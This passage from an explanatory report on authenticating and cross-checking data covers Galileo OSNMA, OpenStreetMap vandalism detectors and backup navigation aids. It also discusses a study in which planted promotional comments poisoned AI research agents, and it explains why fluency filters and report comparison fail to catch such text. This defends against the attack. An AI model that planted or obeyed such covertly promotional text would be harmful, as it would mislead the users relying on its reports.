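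Signing every message would take up too much of the signal. Each satellite has room for only 600 bits of authentication data every 30 seconds, and a single Galileo signature takes at least 512. Galileo therefore signs rarely and uses tags, which are 40-bit codes calculated from the data and a secret key, for routine checks. A random guess at a tag would be right about once in 1.1 trillion attempts.

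Unlike a signature, a tag uses the same key for making and checking, so anyone who can check a tag could also forge one. Galileo gets around this by releasing the key late. The process takes three blocks of 30 seconds:

1. The satellite sends its orbit and clock data.
2. In the next block, it sends the tag for those data.
3. In the block after that, it sends the key.
4. The receiver confirms that the key is genuine.
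5. The receiver uses the key to calculate its own tag from the data. If this matches the tag it received, the data are authentic.

The receiver already holds the data and the tag by the time the key becomes public, so nobody can use the key to forge them.

Step 4 relies on a chain of keys that Galileo prepares in advance. Galileo starts with the last key it will use and applies a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The result is the second-to-last key, and Galileo repeats the calculation until it reaches the first key, called the root key.

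A toy version of the function squares a four-digit number and keeps the middle four digits of the result. Starting from 7391, this gives 6268, then 2878, then 2828. Galileo would sign 2828 as the root key and release the others in reverse order, beginning with 2878. A receiver can square 2878, get 2828 and conclude that the key belongs to the chain. When 6268 arrives, the receiver checks in the same way that it gives 2878. Someone who knows only 2878 can't calculate the next key directly. A computer could quickly try all 10,000 four-digit numbers, but Galileo's keys are 128 bits long, so there are far too many to try.

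The receiver checks the signature on the root key with Galileo's public key. It can download the public key with its certificates from a Galileo website or receive it from the satellites. If the key comes from the satellites, the receiver checks it against a trusted value already in its memory. *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, from EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, describes storing this value as a one-off step that needs an internet connection. The value is expected to last more than ten years, the public key several years and the root key several months.

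Not all satellites can transmit authentication data at once, so a satellite's tags also cover data from its neighbours. A receiver can therefore check data from satellites that are sending no tags themselves.

The late release works only if the receiver's clock is accurate to within 30 seconds. Otherwise the receiver can't confirm that a tag arrived before the key became public. A slower type of tag, whose key follows five minutes later, suits receivers with less accurate clocks. Spoofing can change a receiver's clock, as airline crews found, so the receiver needs an independent source of time, such as an internal clock or a secure connection to a time server.

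### How long the check takes

A receiver that has just started up needs longer to get an authenticated position than an ordinary one. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) gives these times, which 95% of starts should meet:

| What the receiver already holds | Time to first authenticated position |
|---|---|
| The public key and a verified root key | 130 seconds |
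| The public key only | 300 seconds |
| Neither | Up to 6 hours |

The six-hour wait happens because the satellites broadcast the public key only once every six hours. A receiver with an internet connection can download the key instead.

An ordinary Galileo receiver typically gets its first position in 30 to 60 seconds. Galan-Figueras and colleagues report that existing OSNMA receivers take about 100 seconds on average, even in good conditions with the keys already stored. They reduced this to 68.8 seconds on signals recorded under an open sky, mainly by using incomplete blocks and reconstructing missing data. Some of these gains require a clock correct to within 17 or 25 seconds instead of 30.

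The delay matters most at start-up. Once a receiver is running, Galileo aims to give it newly authenticated data for at least four satellites every 30 seconds, at least 95% of the time.

### Who uses it

Heavy road vehicles were the first large market for OSNMA. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a smart tachograph with OSNMA, according to EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records a driver's hours and the vehicle's position so that authorities can enforce limits on driving time. A driver or haulier might want to falsify that record, which gives the EU a reason to require authentication in tachographs before other uses.

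Catalano (2026), in *OSNMA success stories and new support tools*, estimated the tachograph market at about 2 million units, which may include some without OSNMA, and expected it to reach 10 million by 2034. The market for timing receivers, which keep power grids and telephone networks synchronised, was under 20,000 units. Catalano also listed users' concerns, including battery drain, a longer wait for the first position and the fact that OSNMA authenticates only Galileo.

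EUSPA's *OSNMA-enabled receivers* lists 28 products from 15 manufacturers, for uses such as surveying, drones, farm machinery and ships. The list relies on the manufacturers' own information, which the agency does not test. None of the products is for airliners.

Airliners and large ships have had the most serious trouble with spoofing, but they are further behind in adopting OSNMA. By February 2026 an ICAO panel had endorsed adding it to the international standards for aviation equipment, though the proposal still needed approval. Its use for ship navigation depends on an IMO decision. The EU's terms rule out relying on OSNMA where lives are at stake unless certified equipment supplements it. A crew flying over the Black Sea is therefore unlikely to have this protection yet.

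### What a signed message leaves open

OSNMA authenticates the satellite's coordinates in the position equation (xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ), which the receiver gets from the message, but not the range (pᵢ), which the receiver measures itself. A signed message does not by itself prove when or from where the signal arrived. EUSPA acknowledges that the service does not prevent spoofing, although it makes some false data recognisable.

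OSNMA should be more useful against the false orbital data that can linger in a receiver after spoofing ends. A receiver that stored only authenticated data could keep false orbits for Galileo satellites out of its memory. It would still be exposed through GPS, because OSNMA doesn't cover GPS data. EUSPA plans to add authentication for that data.

Galileo's next service will authenticate the range as well. EUSPA's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that Galileo will encrypt one of its ranging signals and publish short pieces of it online, locked with OSNMA keys it has not yet released. When Galileo releases a key, the receiver can unlock the matching piece and compare it with the signal it recorded earlier. Internal tests began on 3 December 2025, and EUSPA aimed to have nearly all the satellites encrypting the signal by the end of 2026.

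### The American equivalent

GPS still has no authentication service for civilian users. A presidential directive requires the Department of Transportation to develop requirements and a strategy for authenticating civil signals. In April 2026, *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) still described work on a "technical approach and plan" with the defence and transportation departments.

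*DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski, 2026) describes two approaches planners are pursuing to authenticate GPS. In one, the satellites would broadcast authentication for both data and range on the newer L1C, L2C and L5 signals. In the other, a separate channel would carry proof that the existing messages are authentic, with the Coast Guard involved.

Sending proof for the existing messages over a separate channel may help sooner, because it would cover the older L1 C/A signal without any change to the satellites. According to the U.S. Space Force (2026), L1 C/A is the fully operational civil GPS signal, while L2C remains pre-operational. But the proof would authenticate only the data, and receivers would need some way to get the proof.

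Engineers are also developing Chimera, a technique for authenticating the range as well as the data. The Cipher Brief reported that the US Air Force's research laboratory would test it on the satellite NTS-3, which went into orbit on 12 August 2025, according to Scott (2025), in *Four Pillars of Modernization*. Scott described a version that would receive keys over a faster channel and authenticate a signal in about six seconds, far less time than OSNMA's first check takes. Development is at an early stage. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026), published in August 2026, is a first draft of a format for delivering such keys and is labelled experimental.

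### Edit history as evidence

OpenStreetMap offers weaker provenance. Contributors don't sign their edits, so a reader has to trust the server's log of them. The log lets moderators trace and undo an account's work after an attack, but it shows only which account made a change, not whether the change is accurate or who was behind the account.

The log also records little about how someone made an edit. AI programs now trace roads and buildings from aerial images, and OSM has no consistent way of labelling the results, according to Tockner's *Measuring the Impact of AI Adoption on the Sustainability of OpenStreetMap*, a thesis summary from September 2026. Tockner has to estimate the share of AI-assisted mapping from the labels that do exist, the use of building and road datasets from Microsoft and Google, and the use of an editing program with AI features. Tockner states the lack of consistent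 labels as background and did not measure how many edits are missing one.

Andorful, Herfort and colleagues (2025) reported similar findings in an earlier study, *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping*. They found complaints about inadequate labelling in OSM's community discussions and tested whether software could recognise AI-assisted roads afterwards. The software worked best on benchmark data that humans hadn't edited and worse on real edits, and the researchers judged the approach uncertain and unstable over time. A machine-drawn road may be hard to distinguish from others once a volunteer has corrected it.

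Labeling AI-made roads would be useful even though they aren't necessarily wrong. A program that mistakes dry riverbeds for roads may make the same error across a whole region, and a label would let volunteers find and recheck all its work. Developers also train AI models on OSM data, and without labels they can't easily leave out roads that another model drew. Labels would do little against deliberate poisoning, because a vandal could leave them off.

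### Signatures on web text

Web browsers already use signatures. When someone opens a Reddit thread over a secure connection, the browser uses a certificate to confirm that the page came from Reddit, and an agent's software can do the same. But the certificate covers the whole page, including any comment a scammer has added, so the agent can't use it to tell the scammer from an honest customer.

Content credentials attach evidence of a file's origin to the file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or publisher adds a signed record of, for example, which device made the file and what edits followed. The record contains a digest of the content, so software can detect a later change that the record doesn't account for.

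Signed credentials work better for photographs and video than for the text agents read. Copying a paragraph from one page to another usually removes its credentials. The model receives only plain text, so the agent's software would have to check any signature first and pass on the result. Most web pages have no credentials, so a missing credential is not a sign of fraud, and an agent that accepted only signed text would be unable to use nearly all of the web.

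Even if every web page were signed, the agent would have to decide which signers to believe. A Galileo receiver trusts only one signer and can store what it needs to check that signer's signatures. On the web, a valid signature from a stranger proves only that the stranger wrote the text, and a company posing as a satisfied customer could sign its posts too.

### Approved and blocked sources

An agent's developer can give it a list of approved sources in advance. This suits questions with an obvious authority. For example, an agent looking for an airline's customer service number could accept it only from the airline's own website, which would exclude the false numbers that scammers post on forums.

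The list needs to be narrow, though, because some of those numbers also appeared on government and university websites, and a developer who approved every government website would let some of them through. Many other questions have no obvious authority, and for those, whoever writes the list decides which views the user sees.

A list of blocked sources leaves more of the web available. Zhang and colleagues tested such a list on Co-STORM, one of the research agents in their Cornell study. They ran all 176 questions twice, once normally and once while blocking eight platforms for user-generated content, including Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube. Blocking a platform stops text planted there from reaching the agent, so the test measured what the reports lost without those platforms.

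| Average per question | No blocking | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources (0 to 1) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The agent did not search more to replace the missing pages. Another language model scored quality by marking coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average mark fell by less than 1%, which makes blocking seem to have almost no effect on quality.

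Zhang and colleagues warn against that interpretation. The score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, so it barely changes when community knowledge is lost. The diversity measure also captures little of what makes informal, first-hand accounts distinctive. For example, an agent can use a company's help pages to write a fluent, well-organised report on cancelling an internet contract. Customers on Reddit might have added that the company keeps charging people after they cancel, but a judge who has never seen their thread won't know that this information is missing.

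According to the paper's abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but the measured fall is too small to establish this. The test can't show that blocking is harmless either. A better test would use questions that people can answer from first-hand experience, and have those people judge both versions of each report. The loss probably varies by topic, since some topics depend heavily on public pages and others hardly use them. It may also be greater for OmniThink, which has fewer pages to lose.

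Blocking also misses public sites that are not on the list and ordinary websites that someone has hacked. It is a reasonable choice for subjects with good official sources, such as medicines, but for restaurant tips it removes much of what the user wanted.

### Authentic but false

All these methods establish where a statement came from, but a genuine source can still be wrong. Galileo authenticates messages even from satellites whose status is "unhealthy", which receivers should not rely on. The tag on such a message matches because the message came from Galileo, so the receiver has to check the health status separately and exclude that satellite.

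A source can also sign false data. If ships signed their AIS broadcasts, it would be hard to impersonate another vessel, but the tanker Hyperion could still have signed its false positions near Vladivostok. The signature would have linked those positions to the ship, which would help a regulator afterwards. The same applies to trusted insiders, such as the contractors working for Google who vandalised OSM in 2012. Their signatures would have been valid, but Google could have identified them sooner.

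A signature also can't show that the right person was using the key or account. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell sharply for a few minutes, until the AP and the White House denied the report. Anyone who checked the source would have found that the post came from the AP's real account.

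If something similar happens to one of Galileo's keys, its operators can revoke the key and can broadcast an alert telling receivers to stop using OSNMA. The European Union commits to publishing a notice within 30 hours of confirming such an event. But until the operators discover that someone else has the key, receivers will accept whatever that person signs.

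## Spotting false data by how it looks

When a signature is missing or proves too little, a defender can still check the data itself. Anomaly detection flags data that is abnormal or physically impossible.

### Scores and thresholds

An anomaly detector needs a model of normal data, a score for how far each new item departs from that model, and a threshold above which it raises an alarm. In the Georgia Tech study of ships, the model was a ship holding its course and speed, the main score was the ship's distance from its predicted position, and the threshold was 5 km. The Santa Barbara team built a graph of phones that had passed each other and scored each phone by its links to real drivers.

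A stricter threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Three rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. Recall is the share of bad items it catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of good items it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are bad.

OSM's editing limit works like a simple detector with a single score, the number of edits in an hour. HeiGIT counted 895 users whom moderators blocked for vandalism in the first ten months of 2023. A limit of 1,000 edits would have missed 601 of them, a recall of about a third. Raising the limit to 5,000 would have cut the number of affected newcomers by almost nine-tenths, to 352, but would have let through about half of the changesets that the lower limit stopped. The limit's designers meant it only to contain mass edits, so the low recall is not a failure by their standard.

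Some programs learn only what ordinary data looks like and flag the outliers. Gheyas and colleagues warn that this produces many false alarms and many misses, because unusual edits are often honest. French mappers, for example, often draw one building as several small, oddly shaped pieces. Other programs learn from edits that people have labelled good or bad. These programs need someone to find bad edits first, and they do poorly on kinds of vandalism missing from the examples.

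### Clues in a map edit

Detectors for OSM combine several kinds of clue:

- The editor's record, such as the age of the account, the number of weeks it has been active and its past edits.
- The size of the change, including how many objects it creates or deletes and how large an area it covers.
- The surroundings, such as whether a new building overlaps a lake, or how many people have edited the same object before.
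- The text, such as a changed name, strange characters in a tag or a very short comment.

Every clue has innocent explanations. One detector wrongly flagged the punctuation in a web address as vandalism, and it flagged garden cabins because they stood under trees. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, which lists similar warning signs for volunteers, none of them means anything alone.

### Two classifiers and their scores

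OSMWatchman, a program from 2020, looked for vandalised buildings in OpenStreetMap. It used a random forest, in which many decision trees each put an edit through a series of tests and then vote. Its developers had no collection of real vandalism, so they drew fake buildings into copies of the map for two places in France and two in Germany.

After training on Aubervilliers, a suburb of Paris, the program detected the fakes there very well. It did poorly in the German town of Stuhr and found none in the two rural areas. Training on Aubervilliers and Stuhr together did not solve the problem. Building shapes, data sources and the number of active mappers vary from place to place, so learning what is normal in a Paris suburb is of little help in judging data from a Breton village.

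Even the good results need some caution, because the developers also had to invent editing records for their imaginary vandals and gave most of them poor ones. The program therefore partly learned its developers' assumptions about vandals.

Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022), in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, collected real cases by searching OSM's history from 2014 to 2019 for reverts whose comments mentioned vandalism, then tracing the changesets those reverts had repaired. They added an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary changesets, for a total of 18,276 examples. They kept each user's changesets in the same data split so that no program could score well by recognising an account it had trained on.

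The detector Ovid is a neural network with an attention mechanism. A changeset may contain dozens of harmless edits and one bad one, and a plain average would make the bad one hard to detect. Attention gives each edit a relevance score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. If three edits score 2, 0 and 0, the conversion raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 1 and 1, and divides each result by their sum of 9.39. The first edit gets 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. Ovid learns from the training examples which edits should get high scores.

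Tempelmeier and Demidova trained Ovid and several older detectors on the reverted changesets. They then tested the detectors on held-out changesets from the same collection and on a separate list of about 1,000 bad changesets that volunteers had identified in 2018, again mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

| Detector | Accuracy, reverted changesets | Accuracy, volunteers' list | Vandalism caught, volunteers' list |
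|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| OSMPatrol (hand-written rules) | 57.1% | 53.9% | 91.8% |
| OSMWatchman (random forest) | 75.2% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| WDVD (random forest built for Wikidata) | 75.1% | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| Ovid | 81.4% | 70.1% | 70.8% |

Ovid did best overall, but every detector lost accuracy on the second list. OSMPatrol caught nearly all the vandalism by flagging nearly everything. OSMWatchman's accuracy fell almost to chance, although the comparison is a little unfair because the program was designed only for buildings.

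The editor's record was the most useful clue. Without it, Ovid's accuracy on the reverted changesets fell from 81.4% to 72.3%, while a version that used only the record reached 77.6%. So Ovid relies more on the account's history than on the edit itself, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. The examples also contain only vandalism that somebody noticed, so the scores are weak evidence of how well Ovid detects the subtle falsification that volunteers miss.

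### Why most alarms are false

In both tests, half the changesets were vandalism, but in real use almost none are, and this difference matters more than a few points of accuracy.

Suppose that OSM receives 4 million edits a day, that 0.1% of them are malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of the bad edits and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. All these rates are assumptions. There are then 4,000 bad edits and 3,996,000 good ones. The detector flags 3,600 bad edits and 39,960 good ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. In general:

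precision = (recall × bad share) ÷ (recall × bad share + false-alarm rate × good share)

On a test set that was half vandalism, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Keeping the recall at 90% and the bad share at 0.1%, the false-alarm rate has to become very small before most flags are right:

| False-alarm rate | Good edits flagged per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
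| 1% | 39,960 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 3,996 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 400 | 90% |

A real detector would also lose recall as its threshold moved, so the lower rows are optimistic.

The assumed rates are realistic. OSM users create, change or delete more than 3 million map features a day, according to Development Seed (2024), a mapping company whose staff helped build OSM's main review tool. Mapbox's *Validating every change* (2018) reports 160 spam incidents, 100 harmful deletions, 50 obscene labels and 20 pieces of graffiti per million changes, a total of 0.033%. This total excludes 570 incorrect labels per million, many of them probably honest mistakes. At a rate of 0.033%, only about 3% of the imaginary detector's flags would be right.

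The same calculation applies to Ovid's own figures. Its precision of 80.4% and recall of 83.0%, on a test set that was half vandalism and half good changesets, imply that it flagged about 20% of the good ones. Mapbox estimated that 0.2% of the 30,000 changesets uploaded each day, or 60, were vandalism. Ovid would catch about 50 of these and flag about 6,100 good changesets, so roughly one flag in 120 would be right.

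Tempelmeier and Demidova suggest that a stricter setting, with 97% precision and 20% recall, could support a system that blocks changesets automatically. At Mapbox's rate, that setting would block about 12 bad changesets and about 185 good ones a day. The estimate of 185 is rough because it depends on only about 11 false alarms in the test, but automatic blocking would be unfair to mappers unless the true number were many times lower.

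A detector with low precision can still save people a lot of work. In the 4-million example, a volunteer checking edits at random would find one bad edit in 1,000, while one checking only flagged edits would find one in 12. On Wikidata, a public database that anyone can edit, researchers built a random forest that cut the number of edits needing review by up to 98% while still catching 89% of the vandalism.

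The share of bad edits also changes from day to day. If 5% of a day's edits were malicious, as might happen while a script was deleting a city's data, 83% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Anomaly detection is therefore most reliable against the mass attacks that people would notice anyway, and least reliable against a lone false edit.

### What OSM volunteers use now

The main review tool is OSMCha (OpenStreetMap Changeset Analyzer), which Wille Marcel wrote in 2015. It collects changesets, flags suspicious ones and lets volunteers search and inspect them. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *OSMCha* lists it as active, with a release in August 2025. In July 2025, OpenStreetMap US, the non-profit that hosts it, announced that financial support for its charter projects, including OSMCha, was ending.

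OSMCha uses rules to check OpenStreetMap edits. In *Spatiotemporal Analysis of OpenStreetMap Editing Activities in Japan Using the OSMCha*, Seto collected 740,038 changesets made in Japan from 2022 to 2025 and identified 60 rules, which cover implausible shapes and tags, very large changes, the contributor's history, and edits to sensitive objects such as major roads.

A "suspicious" flag in OSMCha means that a changeset is worth checking. The tool flagged 40.7% of changesets in 2022 and 28.8% in 2025. If the share of vandalism in Japan is close to Mapbox's 0.2%, fewer than 1% of the flags point to vandalism. The most common reason for a flag, accounting for about a quarter of the total, was that the mapper was new. Another common reason was that the mapper had asked for a review.

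Seto attributes most of the fall in the rate to changes in the rules rather than to improvements in Japanese mapping. The rule for invalid tag changes fired 11,148 times in 2023 and never in 2025. Over the same two years, flags for users with several past blocks rose from 177 to 3,710. Seto concludes that the tool shifted from checking the map data to checking the people editing it. Ovid had also relied most on the editor's record.

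Treating newcomers as suspicious can raise false alarms when relief workers most need the map, as happened after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024, when volunteers rushed to map the damaged area. Flags reached 15,385 that month, the highest in the four years, and about half of all changesets in Japan carried one. OSMCha flagged more than 7,000 changesets because the contributors were new. Nothing suggests an attack, and the flags increased because the crowd of mappers was unusual.

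Newcomers do make mistakes, so flagging them makes some sense. *First changeset review insights for Andhra Pradesh, India*, an OSM diary entry, describes an OSMCha review of first edits from early 2026, in which the reviewer rated 32% as good and found minor problems in another 49%. These newcomers needed teaching more than moderation.

Machine learning has a smaller public role. Development Seed wrote in June 2024 that OSM had no open approach based on it. Companies had used it for their own copies, however. *Introducing OpenStreetMap user embeddings* (Li and Anderson, 2021) describes a detector that represents each mapper by a list of numbers. People who edit the same objects or work in similar ways get similar lists, so someone unlike an object's usual editors stands out. The lists improved Facebook's detector by 1.3%, and the company used it on its own map and on Daylight, a checked version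 of OSM that it published. The examples of vandalism came from OSMCha, so the detector may have missed some of the same vandalism as that tool.

In 2018 Mapbox's software checked labels for obscenities in 100 languages, estimated whether a shape could be a building, and looked for drastic changes to stable objects. Staff then reviewed about 80,000 grouped changes a day and flagged 1,000 to 2,000 of them. Martinelli's summary of the talk, *Can we validate every change on OSM?* (2018), called this "bulletproof protection", but the antisemitic names around New York reached Mapbox's customers the same year.

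Volunteers made 58,000 checks with OSMCha in the year to June 2024, according to Development Seed, which is fewer than the hypothetical detector would flag in a day and a half. One check can cover a changeset with many edits, so the real gap is narrower, but it is still large. In 2023 someone changed the name of the Taj Mahal, and mappers in Kerala took 13 days to catch it. OSMCha can display that edit clearly, so the delay was probably due to a shortage of people looking.

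### Planted text reads too well

A filter has less evidence for judging web text than for judging a map edit. An agent usually receives a passage without its author's record, so the filter has to judge mainly by the wording.

A standard filter uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and:

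perplexity = 1 ÷ (the geometric mean of those probabilities)

If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. Replacing the last word with one of probability 0.001 raises it to 11. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text works against some older attacks on retrieval, in which a program searched for strings of words that would rank highly and produced near-gibberish.

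Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell team that simulated planted Reddit comments, tested whether three measures of fluency could detect their own planted text. They compared 300 ordinary passages from public pages with 300 passages of the same length that ended in a planted recommendation. They report the results as AUROC, the accuracy measure that the Santa Barbara team used for its ranking of phones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

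| Measure | Ordinary text | Planted text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.51 | 3.29 | 0.675 |
| Average rank of each word among the model's guesses | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.615 |
| Binoculars, which compares two models | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.650 |

Lower numbers mean more fluent text, so the planted passages were more fluent than the real ones. The AUROC figures are for a filter that flags fluent text, the reverse of the standard one, which discards clumsy text. The standard filter would do worse than chance here, discarding real customers' comments and keeping the advertisement.

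Reversing the filter would not fix it. If the perplexity scores follow bell curves with the averages and spreads that Zhang and colleagues report, a threshold that caught half the planted passages would also discard about 31% of the ordinary ones. That would be too many to lose even if planted text were common. Two of the measures used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Binoculars used it with a larger version, so a newer model might separate the texts better. But fluent writing is normal on the web, so it is weak evidence of fraud whichever model measures it.

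### Comparing whole reports

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of poisoning in the finished report. For each successful attack, they compared the poisoned report with the agent's report on the same question without planted text. The similarity averaged 0.86 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80.

They conclude that this kind of filtering is ineffective, and they are probably right about filters that look for odd-sounding reports, since one invented restaurant hardly changes a page about Austin. But the comparison makes the poisoned reports look more normal than it should, because the clean pairs answered different questions on the topic and would differ more. Two clean reports on the same question would be a fairer baseline. In practice, a user has no clean report to compare with.

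### What screening by a language model would cost

A language model could instead read each retrieved passage and judge whether it looks like covert promotion, which takes one extra model call per passage. Screening only public pages such as Reddit threads would add from 1.4 calls per question for OmniThink to 5.3 for STORM, an increase of 7% to 11%. Screening every page would add 5.9 to 28.4 calls per question, an increase of 33% to 61%.

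Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many planted passages such a screen would catch or how many honest ones it would reject. A small program trained for the job would cost less to run, but they point out that no labelled collection of planted and genuine posts exists, and that marketers would keep changing their methods. The program would also discard honest comments that name a product. Wikidata's developers have had labelled examples of vandalism since 2015, and *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes a line of detectors developed from that data, including a random forest that uses 47 measurements and a simpler model meant for everyday use.

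False alarms probably do less harm to an agent than to OSM, where each one takes a volunteer's time or offends an honest mapper. If a screen wrongly rejected 1% of good pages, an agent that read 12.5 pages per question, as Co-STORM does, would lose a good page in about 12% of its answers, but it would usually have others to use. An agent's developer can therefore set a stricter threshold than a map's moderators can. The exception is an obscure question that only one honest page answers, because rejecting that page leaves the agent with no honest source.

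## Checking one source against another

A filter that only checks whether each item looks normal will pass a false item that does. Cross-checking compares a source with others that should agree with it, so it can catch a plausible falsehood. How much it catches depends on whether a single fault or attacker could have made all the sources wrong.

### What a satellite receiver can check by itself

Aviation receivers compare satellites with one another using a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Four satellites are just enough to fix a position, and each additional one provides a measurement to check it against. The receiver calculates how far away each satellite should be if the calculated position is right, and subtracts this from the measured distance. If the differences, called residuals, are larger than ordinary noise would explain, at least one measured distance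 is wrong. Receivers set the threshold so that noise alone has a 1-in-15,000 chance of raising an alarm.

With five satellites, a receiver can detect a fault but can't tell which satellite caused it. Leaving out any one satellite leaves four, and some position will normally fit four ranges exactly, so every group of four looks equally good. With six, leaving one out leaves five, which still have a spare equation. Only the group without the faulty satellite has ranges that are consistent with one another, so the receiver can drop that satellite and continue. The US National Academies (1995), in *The Global Positioning System: A Shared National Asset*, pointed out that this also depends on where the satellites are in the sky relative to the user.

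The method suits faults that are rare and independent. The European Space Agency notes that RAIM for civil aviation usually assumes only one satellite is faulty, because the chance of several failing together is negligible. A forger who supplies all the signals breaks that assumption. The counterfeit ranges all fit one false position, so the residuals stay small and the receiver reports a valid fix.

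A receiver that picks up a mixture of genuine and forged signals may raise an alarm and still be unable to recover. Suppose it tracks eight satellites and the signals from six are forged. If it can leave out only one satellite, at least one genuine range remains among the forgeries, so no group of seven agrees. If it could leave out two, it would find six ranges that agree, all of them forged, and discard the two genuine ones.

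Engineers are developing an advanced form of RAIM that allows for several faults and combines GPS with Galileo. Using more satellite systems helps when one fails or when a forger imitates only one. RTÉ's *Why planes are getting 'lost' due to GPS spoofing and jamming* lists receivers of this kind among the industry's responses. But all four systems send faint radio signals from space, and the same interference can reach them all. IALA's *Resilient Position, Navigation and Timing (PNT)*, a draft guideline from the international body for lighthouses and other marine navigation aids, describes satellite signals as vulnerable to interference and common failure modes. Signed messages such as OSNMA add a different kind of evidence, but only about the data in the signal.

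### Independent aids on aircraft

Large airliners carry inertial units as standard, and these can check GNSS unless spoofing has contaminated them. Even a purely inertial position drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour, so after six hours over an ocean it can show that a GNSS position 100 miles away is wrong, but it can't detect an error of three miles.

Radio beacons on the ground don't drift. With distance measuring equipment (DME), the aircraft sends a pair of pulses, the ground station replies, and the delay gives the distance to within half a mile or 3%, whichever is greater. Distances from two or more stations give a position. An older type of beacon, VOR, gives a direction accurate to about one degree, which is about one mile at a distance of 60 miles.

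The United States is removing some of its VOR beacons as GPS routes replace the old ones. The FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of a manual for pilots, describes how aircraft can navigate if GPS fails. Aircraft that can navigate by DME would usually continue along their planned route. For the others, the FAA keeps enough VOR beacons that an aircraft anywhere in the contiguous states is within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without GPS. VOR routes are less efficient, and the FAA does not require aircraft to carry fuel for a diversion to such an airport. Some private aircraft that use an enhanced form of GPS need not carry a VOR receiver.

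The beacons share no signal with GNSS, but the aircraft software that uses them may depend on it. CANSO warns that interference can stop the flight management computer from tuning beacons automatically, so pilots may have to select them by hand. It also sees a long-term trend toward software relying more on GNSS, even in systems meant as backups.

Radar can also have a hidden dependence on GNSS. It doesn't need satellites to detect an aircraft's echo, but some radars use GNSS time to stamp their data before sending it to the control centre. If the clock is wrong, the tracks can disappear from the controller's screen. Multilateration locates an aircraft by comparing when its signal reaches several ground stations. Most such systems synchronise their stations by GNSS, so errors in GNSS time become errors in position. In the control region that reported 2,653 cases of interference in 2024, only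 one affected radar, but radar coverage does not reach the middle of an ocean.

### Independent aids at sea and on the road

On 1 October 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency issued guidance encouraging the maritime sector not to rely entirely on GPS. According to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026), the agency told shipowners, ports and yacht crews to understand the risk and review their contingency arrangements. It also expects many alternatives to GNSS to be unavailable at scale in the near term. Government research from 2023 estimated that a seven-day outage would cost the maritime industry £1.5 billion, including £1.31 billion in port operations.

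For now, the agency's advice depends largely on seamanship. In its standing notice on electronic aids, *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1*, it tells officers on watch to verify positions by other methods, including non-electronic ones. A compass bearing on a lighthouse doesn't depend on satellite signals, but it requires a visible lighthouse and an officer who is practised at taking bearings.

Britain is also planning eLoran, a modern version of a radio navigation aid from the Second World War. Its land-based transmitters broadcast at 100 kHz, far below GNSS frequencies, and their signal is much stronger at the receiver. IFSMA, the international federation of shipmasters' associations, reports that the government has funded a full positioning service for England, Wales and the English Channel by 2030, with wider coverage from 2032. A partnership with France may bring those dates forward. The UK Hydrographic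 Office's *UKHO supports UK resilience in positioning, navigation and timing* lists eLoran and a National Timing Centre among the country's new measures. The government announced £155 million for this work in November 2025, according to GPS World's *UK Working Group discusses next steps to protect PNT*. As of late 2026, ships in British waters can't yet navigate by eLoran.

Communications satellites in low orbit may provide another backup. In The Maritime Executive, the engineer Zak Kassas's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* explains that receivers can compute a position from the signals of networks such as Starlink without the operator's involvement. These signals come from different satellites on different frequencies, so an attack on GNSS need not affect them, but receivers still need a clear view of the sky. Laboratories are still developing the method.

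A vehicle can also compare its surroundings with a stored map. The British company Voyant demonstrated this in October 2026 on an uncrewed boat in the Solent, the strait off southern England (MarineLink, *Voyant Demos GPS-Denied Navigation on Autonomous Vessel for UK MOD*, 2026). The software used a particle filter, which starts with many guesses at the boat's position. It compares the radar picture with what the map predicts for each guess, discards the poor matches, and repeats this as the boat moves. Robotaxis do something similar, matching data from cameras and lidar (laser distance sensing) to detailed maps that their operators prepare in advance. Most private cars still rely mainly on GNSS, with wheel sensors and a road map to fill the gaps.

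Map matching doesn't depend on live satellite signals, but it does depend on the map, which is itself reference data. Vehicles that load the same faulty map can all make the same error. Surveyors probably used GNSS to make the map, although spoofing signals today can't change a survey finished last year. The sensors can check only what is in view, such as which lane the car is in.

### How much a majority is worth

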